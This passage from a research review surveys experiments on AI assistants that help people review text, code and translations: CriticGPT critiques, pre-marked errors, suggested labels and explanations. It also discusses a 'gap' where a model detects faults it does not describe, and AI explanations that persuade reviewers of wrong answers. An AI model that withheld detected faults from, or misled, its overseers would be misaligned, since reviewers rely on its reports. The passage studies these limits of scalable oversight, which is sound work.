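| Reviewers who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the list led people to real flaws they would otherwise have missed. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who accepted everything on the list would also "find" the flaw whenever it was there, so the difference alone isn't enough evidence. But accepting everything should have lowered the share of valid critiques, and that share barely changed.

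The number of invalid critiques still rose, because people wrote more critiques overall. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), reported that assisted people found 50% more "flaws". Some of these were not real flaws, since more than a quarter of the critiques were invalid, with or without help. Assisted reviewers also missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

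A bigger limitation is that every summary in this check had a serious flaw, so a reviewer would have done well even if the list only made them more suspicious. The check can't show how often a list leads people to reject a good summary. In *STORYSUMM*, for example, annotators who worked from GPT-4's list caught more of the faulty summaries but also rejected many good ones. Anyone repeating the 2022 design should include texts with no serious fault.

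### CriticGPT: a critic trained on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques. They tested it mainly on short pieces of Python code, so their results are only indirect evidence of how critiques would help someone judge a report or a story. A bug can usually be tied to particular lines, and running the program often shows whether it is real. A critique such as "the report plays down the side effects" can't be tied to particular lines or checked by running a program.

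To produce training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT wrote. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on their own description. They rated each critique on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall. The researchers then trained CriticGPT by RLHF, with a reward model based on the overall ratings.

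Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable. On ordinary faulty code, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when given a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors reviewing the code on their own. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

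McAleese and colleagues also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than the unaided contractors'. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them, so they improved the critique's precision more than its recall.

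That work is useful, but it did little to make raters prefer the teams' critiques. Raters preferred a team's critique to an unaided contractor's 60% of the time, and they preferred one by CriticGPT alone to the contractor's about as often. A person had already caught each of the natural bugs in this test, so it doesn't show whether teams would catch the faults that people usually miss.

### How long should the list be?

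A longer critique is more likely to mention any given real fault, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern across models: those that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. They therefore built a search procedure that lets the user choose the critique's length.

A CriticGPT critique consists of quoted pieces of code, each followed by a comment. The procedure forces the model to begin a quotation, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four versions. The reward model scores them, and the best two go on to the next round, where the procedure forces another quotation and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure picks the one with the highest value of

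reward score + m × number of quoted passages,

where m is a number the user sets. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With m = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With m = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. The standard setting gave about four comments per critique. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best human judgements, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of judgements and training a model on it for each one.

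OpenAI later had to choose a setting for a tool that its own engineers use every day. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that can search the whole project and run programs, which CriticGPT could not. They accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because people stop using a noisy tool. Their rule is to show a finding when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

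P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

The same rule applies to the drug report with conflicting patient counts. Suppose catching the wrong count saves an hour of later trouble, checking any flag takes 3 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5 minutes by distracting the reviewer. Then the flag is worth showing if the chance p that it is correct satisfies 60p − 3 − 5(1 − p) > 0, or p above about 12%. For a clumsy sentence, where catching the fault would save only 5 minutes, p has to be above 80%. A single confidence threshold for all flags will therefore either hide doubtful flags about serious faults or fill the list with trivia.

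More false alarms are acceptable from an assistant that helps train a writer model automatically than from one that helps people judge text, because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same assistant for both jobs.

Trębacz and colleagues report that when their tool leaves a comment, developers change the code in 52.7% of cases. This shows that developers took the comment seriously, but the comment could still have been wrong, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool. The paper also reports fewer follow-up fixes after code is merged, which is more encouraging, but gives no figure. It warns that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is good.

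### Faults a model detects but does not describe

An empty list can also mislead because the assistant may be able to tell that a text is faulty but not say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues call this the gap between discrimination and critique, and devised a way to measure it.

A discrimination is a probability and a critique is text, so the two are hard to compare directly. The researchers instead compared how well each could be used to choose the better of two summaries that the model had written for the same task. In the discrimination version, the model gave the probability that each summary contained a flaw, and the researchers chose the summary with the lower probability. In the critique version, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the fault was. The researchers used those judgments to choose the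 better summary. The gap is the difference in human-rated quality between the two sets of chosen summaries.

A perfect chooser would beat a random pick from the same pair of summaries 75% of the time, because the random pick is the worse summary half the time and otherwise the same one the chooser picked, which counts as half a win.

On topic-based summaries, the probabilities led to better choices than the critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. Showing people eight critiques per summary helped, but still seemed to lead to worse choices than the probabilities. Results varied on artificial tasks. Critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions, perhaps because a checker with the right answers confirmed each critique, while the probabilities were used without one.

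A gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific fault and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries often draw criticism, which would improve its guesses without identifying a fault it could report to a reviewer.

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether somebody had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, CriticGPT still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques can therefore reveal faults that a predicted probability misses, as well as the reverse, so neither a low probability of error nor an empty list of faults is enough to clear a text. The researchers left the gap between critiques and predicted probabilities to later work.

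### Do reviewers who find more faults judge better?

Reviewers usually have to score texts or choose between them, and a longer list of faults doesn't necessarily improve either judgment. Suppose an assistant adds three minor critiques to each of two drug reports. Both scores fall by a point, and the reviewer prefers the same report as before. If the assistant is better at finding faults in one report, the reviewer's preference may change because of that difference rather than the quality of the reports.

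Both OpenAI teams tried to test judgement directly, and neither got the result it hoped for. Before the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to compare answers with and without critiques. They treated the combined view of five unaided people as the truth and measured how often one assisted person matched it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written ones produced a small improvement that could have been noise. Comparisons did get faster, whereas the later critique-writing task did not. The team gave up on the design because detecting any effect took too much labelling.

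The test was also somewhat biased against the assistant. If a critique revealed a fault that all five unaided people had missed, the test would have marked a reviewer who acted on it as wrong. This is a good reason to use texts with known faults instead of a majority vote.

McAleese and colleagues could tell more reliably which answer was correct, because they used hard programming problems with two solutions each, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect the test was unfair to the critic, since they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. A current model might well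 do better, but the result shows that a critic can beat people at finding planted bugs and still not help them choose the correct solution.

The most favourable evidence comes from ordinary ChatGPT answers, most of which were not code. CriticGPT critiqued answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When a critique reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers rated flawless.

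The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and the paper does not describe choosing the answers behind the 6% in the same way. If CriticGPT had objected to half of the answers rated flawless, 24% of those would be only 12% of the total. Nobody independently checked that the downgrades were correct. Even so, CriticGPT found problems that a first reader had missed, on a different kind of task from the one it had mostly trained on. Critiques seem promising for rechecking texts that have already passed review.

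A later experiment used exam questions, which have known answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. (This is not the Wen who studied persuasive wrong answers.) Participants answered with no help, with two answers from a model, with those answers plus two model critiques, or with all of that plus critiques of the critiques. The models were two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5.

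Share of questions that participants answered correctly:

| Exam and model | No help | Two model answers | Answers and critiques | Critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, large model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, small model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, large model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |
| Average | 39% | 62% | 64% | 64% |

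Wen, Lou and colleagues present this as encouraging for human oversight, since people mostly did better than the model output they were judging. But nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques raised the average by about 2 points, and adding critiques of critiques did not raise it further. When people rather than models wrote the answers and critiques, the first layer of critiques added about 5 points across five easier exams. As in the 2022 comparison task, human critiques seem to have helped more than model ones. These models are weak by current standards, so the experiment is more useful for showing how to measure the effect than for estimating its size today.

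### When the list replaces the reviewer's own search

An experiment on code review suggests why a decent list may add so little. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a list that GPT-4 had written, and a third from a perfect list of the planted problems. The researchers presented the perfect list as machine-made.

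With GPT-4's list, reviewers reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 without it. But the median reviewer found 50% of the planted problems either way. GPT-4's list already contained 42% of them on average, so the reviewers added very little. If they had searched as well as the unaided group and kept every correct item on the list, they would have found about 71%, assuming that the list and the reviewers missed problems independently (1 − 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71). The true figure would be lower because some problems are easy for both to find. The 50% they actually found is consistent with reviewers relying on the list instead of searching for themselves.

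The locations of the reviewers' comments fit this explanation. Reviewers with GPT-4's list tended to stay with the lines on it, and together they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the unaided group. GPT-4's additional problems were also less important than the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the additional problems an average of 1.6 and the planted ones 2.2.

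Reviewers with the perfect list kept nearly everything on it and so found nearly all the planted problems. They didn't finish faster, because they still had to understand and check each comment. Their reviews took 57 minutes on average, compared with 56 with GPT-4's list and 42 with no list, but there were too few reviews for these differences to be significant. Having a list, even a perfect one, didn't make reviewers more confident.

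Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers should see the list only after inspecting the code themselves. They did not test this, and it would take longer, but it would preserve whatever the person can find alone. Developers may not like this order. In a field experiment at a Swedish car-software company, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred a review shown at the start over help on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Wider use of automated review also does not guarantee faster work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments, but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones and took longer on average to close each change.

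### Better lists from current models

Since reviewers with a list tend to find what is on it, a more complete list should help them more. Current models produce much more complete lists. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information from the paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many a reviewer given the combined list would have to sort through.

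The added critiques are also no longer mainly trivial. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They rated the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as significant and well supported more often than the humans' correct ones. The study estimates that 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human had raised. However, the AI reviewers repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would.

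Users seem to like such lists. The AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Neither study measured whether people with an AI critique made better decisions about the papers than people without one. Repeating the 2022 experiment with a current model, long reports and some reports without serious faults would be more informative than another count of errors found.

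### New errors that all reviewers share

McAleese and colleagues argue that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, so judgements might get worse even while reviewers find more faults. Suppose a critic always flags missing confidence intervals in drug reports but never flags missing side effects. Every reviewer who uses it will be inclined to mark down reports without confidence intervals and pass reports that omit side effects. Averaging several scores cancels out some of the mistakes unaided reviewers make, because those mistakes differ, but it can't remove a mistake that every reviewer makes. A writer model trained on the critic-assisted scores will then learn to add confidence intervals and go on omitting side effects.

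*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a shift of this kind in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers labelled texts for which more than one answer was reasonable, and some of them saw a model's suggested labels. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. They followed the suggestions often enough to significantly change the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to score language models, the models appeared to perform better. Critiques may cause a smaller shift, because a critique is less direct than a suggested label and gives a reason that the reviewer can check.

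A very small trial suggests that critiques can also make reviewers' scores more similar. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a machine-learning paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer scores could be more accurate, or they could just reflect the shared critique. High agreement between assisted reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and researchers who report it should say whether the reviewers all used the same critique.

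## Marked passages: does highlighting errors in advance save time?

An assistant can mark suspect words in a text before the reviewer starts, so that the reviewer doesn't have to read a list of critiques and find the place each one refers to. The time savings are mostly small. Translation reviewers who started from a model's marks needed 2% to 12% less time in total, and a large labelling experiment found no saving. The larger savings come from short tasks where much of the work is recording the answer.

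### How the design works

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where companies and researchers regularly pay people to judge which system translates best. In Error Span Annotation, a common method, the reviewer sees the source and translation together, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100.

*Pearmut* (2026), which describes an annotation tool, gives typical instructions. The reviewer clicks on the start and end of an error to mark it, and clicks on an existing mark to change its severity or remove it. Minor errors are matters of style, grammar or word choice, while major errors significantly change the meaning or make the text hard to understand. A mark only has to cover the general area of the error. If content is missing, the reviewer marks a "[missing]" tag at the end of the sentence.

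In an older method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers also record the type of each error, and the score is calculated from the marks. A major error usually lowers the score by 5 points and a minor one by 1 point. A wrong mark that nobody deletes therefore lowers an MQM score automatically, whereas in Error Span Annotation the reviewer can still ignore it when choosing a score.

In the assisted version, the assistant marks errors before the reviewer sees the text. The reviewer keeps, edits or deletes these marks, adds any that are missing, and then scores the text without a suggested score from the assistant. In the drug report, the assistant might mark "420" on page 11 as a major error and a good phrase on page 3 as a minor one. The reviewer would check the number, delete the second mark, add a "[missing]" tag where the dropout rate should be, and then score the report.

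### Half the time per mark, a tenth off the total

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested this design with 21 professional translators, who judged English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human source. The assistant was GEMBA, a prompt that has GPT-4 list translation errors. It favours recall over precision, because deleting a wrong mark takes less time than searching the whole text for a missed error.

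| | Unassisted | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per error span | 71 s | 31 s |
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s |
| Mean score (0–100) | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two reviewers' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same reviewer's scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per error span fell by more than half, but GEMBA had already marked an average of 1.51 spans per segment, so the count includes many that reviewers merely left in place. (The unassisted figure is also puzzling, since 58 seconds divided by 0.45 spans is about 129 seconds, not 71.) Time per span is a sensible measure for someone collecting error spans, perhaps to train a detector. For someone who only needs scores, the time per segment is more useful, and it fell by about 10%.

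Reviewers who start from the same marks will agree more, so Zouhar and colleagues also compared the reviewers' scores with MQM scores that other experts had produced independently. Across individual segments, the correlation was 0.29 for assisted reviewers, 0.24 for unassisted ones and 0.42 for GEMBA alone. The marks seem to have brought reviewers closer to the experts, but GEMBA alone was closer still on this measure. GPT-4 may have seen the data in training, though.

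These evaluations are mainly meant to rank translation systems. To see how many segments a stable ranking needs, the researchers drew random subsets and checked how often each subset put two systems in the same order as the full data. On average, the orders matched 95.2% of the time with marks and 93.9% without. The researchers estimate that 2,000 assisted judgements could give as stable a ranking as 2,500 unassisted ones, which would save more time than working faster on each segment.

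However, this test compares each method with its own full results, so a method can score well by making the same mistake every time. GEMBA alone scored 95.6%. Both GEMBA and the assisted reviewers also ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. The researchers took this as a sign that the method favours systems built on the assistant's own model, and they suggest using two different models to produce the marks.

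The largest saving would have come from skipping the segments in which GEMBA found no errors. These were 23.8% of the total, and skipping them would have saved almost 25% of the budget. When the researchers gave them all a score of 100, only one pair of systems changed places in the ranking. Reviewers did find errors in 12% of these segments, though. Missing them hardly affects an average over hundreds of segments, but in a single report a skipped passage could contain an important error, such as a wrong patient count.

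### Did reviewers simply keep the marks?

Zouhar and colleagues looked for automation bias in three ways. They first counted edits over the course of the task. Reviewers who had learned to click through without checking would have made fewer edits towards the end, but the number stayed constant. This doesn't rule out the possibility that reviewers relied too much on the marks from the start.

The researchers also damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. One sentence about a postponed meeting, for example, ended with the words "squirrels are never". Assisted reviewers marked 71% of these planted errors, and unassisted reviewers marked 56%. But assisted reviewers scored the damaged version below the intact one 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted reviewers.

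Reviewers kept 84% of the assistant's marks in documents just before a planted error and 73% in documents just after one. They apparently noticed that the assistant had missed something and became more sceptical.

Zouhar and colleagues conclude that automation bias was low. That is reasonable for errors this obvious, but a wrong date is harder to notice than a sentence about squirrels. The planted errors also tested only whether reviewers noticed what the assistant had missed, not how often they left a wrong mark in place.

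### Revising one's own marks, another person's or a model's

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) did test wrong marks, as part of a study of whether a second look improves MQM judgements. Three professional translators marked each document from scratch. One then revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks made by a model, either GEMBA or a version of Gemini trained for the task. None of the translators knew whose marks they were revising.

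Translation has no answer key, so the researchers measured quality by whether separate groups of people agreed more after revising marks than on their first attempts. When reviewer A revises her own marks and B revises C's, A has seen neither B's marks nor C's, so copying can't explain any increase in agreement between A and B. The overlap, measured by F1 over marked characters, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese-to-English translations and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English-to-German.

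Revising another person's marks usually helped more than revising one's own, which makes sense because the result combines two people's work. A model's marks also helped. People who started from them agreed more closely with the revised human marks than people who started from scratch did, in every comparison except one, which was a tie.

What reviewers did with the earlier marks (Chinese-to-English / English-to-German):

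| | Their own | Another person's | A model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81% / 83% | 62% / 67% | 48% / 48% |
| Changed | 8% / 6% | 13% / 12% | 23% / 28% |
| Deleted | 11% / 10% | 25% / 21% | 29% / 25% |
| New marks, as a share of the earlier marks | 30% / 41% | 59% / 55% | 174% / 202% |

Much of the benefit came from finding errors that the first pass had missed. Even people revising their own work added 30% to 41% more marks. The people who revised the model's marks had also already marked the same translations from scratch, so familiarity with the text could explain some of the improvement. It could also explain some of the time saved, which was only 12% for Chinese-to-English and 2% for English-to-German.

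The last row of the table shows that an assistant's recall depends on whom you compare it with. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, GEMBA marked over three times as many errors as unassisted reviewers. In Riley's study, people working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the models, one of which was again GEMBA. Riley's reviewers regularly do MQM work and were probably more thorough. An assistant that seems to mark too many errors compared with hurried reviewers may miss most of what careful reviewers find, so it is worth comparing the assistant with the people who will use it.

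To test whether reviewers relied too much on the marks, Riley and colleagues added false ones to one document in each language pair. They chose one or two random words that none of the three reviewers had marked, and labelled them a major error of a random type. On average, reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 24.8% in English-to-German. They edited but didn't delete another 4% to 5%. A few reviewers accounted for many of the unchanged marks. The median reviewer left 8.8% and 13.5% unchanged, respectively, while one left 78.8%.

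Since the words were random, these marks should have been easy to reject. Wrong marks from a real assistant are usually more plausible, so annotators would probably keep more of them. In MQM, each wrong mark kept as a major error would lower the score as much as five real minor errors.

### From a sentence to a long report

The segments that Zouhar and colleagues used averaged 18 words, and the reviewer could see the source next to each one. In a long report, a reviewer who sees "420" marked has to go back to page 2 and then to the published trial to check it. The time saved on short segments is weak evidence of how long that check takes.

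Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that their hotel-summary study had many false marks because the source was long, and people who couldn't quickly find a detail in it marked that detail as wrong. For the same reason, a reviewer who can't quickly find the line that disproves an assistant's mark might well leave the mark in place.

Contradictions are hard to mark with a single highlight because each involves at least two places. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read long model-written articles and highlighted whatever seemed doubtful. One participant questioned how an astronomical object could have been "first detected in 1968" when the text had already mentioned an observation in 1054. Neither date looks wrong on its own, so marking only one would not show the reviewer the problem. An assistant for long reports should link the two marks. If a report gives the same figure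 as "420" in one place and "240" in another, clicking on "420" should also show the sentence with "240".

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) provides current evidence on longer translations. It compares errors marked by people and by four models, none of them among today's strongest, in passages that were often several paragraphs long. When any overlap counted as a match, people agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.51 and with the models at 0.39 to 0.44.

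The models did worse on some of the errors that matter most in reports. For missing content, agreement was 0.36 between people and 0.06 to 0.30 between people and models. For inconsistencies, it was only 0.08 between people and no higher than 0.05 with any model. People also rarely agreed on which passages had no errors (0.10). So skipping "clean" passages, which produced the 25% saving on short segments, is much riskier when the passages are long.

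When the models in Almaghout and colleagues' study gave the position of an error as character numbers, at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the models had quoted. The researchers fixed this by searching for the quoted words and taking the first match. In a report that mentions "420" several times, the first match could be wrong, so the assistant should quote enough of the surrounding sentence to identify the right place.

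### When a mark is expensive to check

The experiment in *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of when marks save time. Twenty-four professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights from a trained error detector, a measure of the translation system's uncertainty, or the edits of earlier human translators.

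None of the highlights, including the human-made ones, made translators consistently faster. But each condition had only three translators per language, so individual differences in speed could hide a modest effect. The type of text seemed to matter more. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow on biomedical abstracts, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

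The highlights did improve accuracy on serious errors. The researchers had planted 13, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them. Yet most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called the highlights distracting or unreliable. Reviewers' opinions are therefore not enough to establish whether marks help.

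A rough calculation for the drug report shows that the time saved depends heavily on how long false marks take to dismiss. Suppose a reviewer would find ten errors alone and spend a minute writing up each one. The assistant correctly marks eight of them, which saves eight minutes of writing, but it also adds eight false marks. If each false mark takes 15 seconds to dismiss, the reviewer loses two minutes and saves six overall. If dismissing each one takes three minutes of searching the trial paper, the reviewer loses 24 minutes and finishes 16 minutes later than without the marks. Both cases assume that the reviewer still reads the whole report. Reading only the marked passages would save far more time, but the reviewer would miss every error the assistant missed.

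The effort of correcting a suggestion also affects whether reviewers reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%.

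So the extra work made people more reluctant to disagree, which had both good and bad effects. Pre-marked text creates a similar imbalance, because keeping a mark takes no effort and deleting it takes a click. In the tool that Zouhar and colleagues used, reviewers could move a mark only by deleting it and drawing a new one. They suggest telling reviewers to leave a mark alone if it is roughly in the right place, since its exact position doesn't affect the score.

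Even with the table on the same screen, some errors were much harder to spot than others. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions printed below the table. Beck and colleagues attribute this to the conceptual understanding these cases required. Placing the source next to a mark therefore helps most with errors like swapped digits, and much less when the reviewer has to understand why a number is the wrong one to use.

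### Suggested labels: 30% faster or no faster

Studies differ on whether suggested labels save time. In *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), eight trained annotators labelled short restaurant reviews with and without suggestions from a model. For "The pizza was delicious", they would record the thing reviewed (pizza), its category (food quality), the opinion word (delicious) and the sentiment (positive). Suggestions cut the average time per item by 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The study did not measure whether the labels were as good, so annotators could have saved some of that time by accepting suggestions too readily.

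Crowdworkers in the preregistered experiment by Schroeder and colleagues had a harder decision to make, choosing which of 20 themes applied to excerpts from community conversations about health and COVID vaccines. The excerpts averaged about 590 characters. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 66 seconds when the interface highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels, and 78 seconds when it listed them below the text. Assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. The experiment therefore can't show that suggestions slow people down, but there was no sign of a 30% saving either.

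The difference makes sense because the two tasks involve different work. The meaning of the pizza sentence is obvious, but recording it takes several clicks in menus and pop-up windows, and a correct suggestion saves those clicks. Deciding whether a comment is really about trust in a community organisation takes thought, even though choosing the theme takes only a click. A suggestion doesn't remove the need for that thought, and it gives the person another opinion to consider. Judging a long report is usually more like the second task.

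The shift in labels mentioned earlier was large. When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, a majority chose only 40% of them. When they did see the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, enough to make a rare reason for getting vaccinated look common.

GPT-4's apparent performance also rose sharply, from an average F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though its output was identical in both cases. The unassisted labels weren't necessarily right, since people often disagreed about the themes. Zouhar and colleagues likewise advise against using pre-marked translations to test automatic error detectors, because the marks will favour the detector that made them. Measuring an assistant's precision and recall requires some texts that people marked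 without seeing its output.

### Highlights that make an answer look right

Highlights can mark supporting evidence instead of errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the key facts in a question and the places where their answers used them. In a word problem, for example, the number of apples might appear in the same colour in the question and in the calculation. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights, and the rest saw the same answers without them.

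| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 62 s | 47 s |
| Accuracy when the answer was right | 79% | 84% |
| Accuracy when the answer was wrong | 72% | 55% |

Students with highlights were about 25% faster but accepted many more wrong answers. The highlights showed that an answer had used facts from the question, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the reasoning was correct. Results varied so much between students that the five-point gain on right answers could easily be chance, though the 17-point loss on wrong answers is less likely to be.

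Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than wrong. On their figures, that holds only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If only half were right, accuracy would fall from about 76% to 70%. Even above 75%, the highlights would make reviewers worse at catching wrong answers. Colourful source links in a report could have the same effect, especially if reviewers don't open them.

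Telling people which highlights to check first, and why, seems to help. In the main *U-Lens* experiment, 18 people checked long model-written answers but could verify only a limited amount. One interface showed only confidence cues. The other ranked the doubtful passages, explained the concern about each and suggested what to do about it. People using the ranked version checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload. Both interfaces drew attention to doubtful text, so the experiment doesn't show whether either was better than unmarked text.

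A similar idea can help people find problems in a large collection of outputs. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) presents an interface for examining thousands of short explanations that a model wrote for its answers about images. The interface displays three automated quality scores and lets users filter by them, for example to find explanations that mention the right objects but make claims the image doesn't support. Sixteen people, mostly PhD students in machine learning, spent ten minutes with this interface and ten with a spreadsheet-like version containing the same information, in an order that varied between participants.

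Participants identified an average of 2.44 potential problems with the filters, compared with 1.69 in the spreadsheet. They opened about the same number of examples in each, so the filters seem to have led them to more suspicious ones. They did not rate the new interface as significantly more efficient, and they reported nearly the same workload with both. Hossain and colleagues counted any problem a participant raised, including doubts about the automated scores, without checking whether it was real. The additional finds could include false alarms, particularly since participants had been told to find as many problems as they could.

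## Evidence or verdict: how much of its opinion the assistant should show

The designer of an assistant that checks the "420" in the drug report has to decide how much of the assistant's work to show the reviewer. The assistant could display everything its search returned, or only the few quotations relevant to the number. It could add its reasoning, a verdict ("inaccurate") and a confidence figure ("65%"). It could also present one argument that the number is right and another that it is wrong.

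A verdict saves the reviewer work but can lead them into a mistake. In the most detailed experiment on this choice, from Google DeepMind, quotations without a verdict worked best on doubtful claims. The advantage disappeared once the reviewers had practice, so showing only quotations is a good starting point for a design but not a settled rule.

### Explanations are quick to read and persuasive when wrong

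In an early comparison, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages (nearly 1,900 words), a short explanation with a verdict of true or false, both, or two explanations supporting opposite answers. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2023, wrote the explanations.

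People were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% without help. They took one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But the model's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did when it was wrong. The table therefore splits every group's results by whether the single explanation was right, including groups that never saw it.

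| Shown to participants | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

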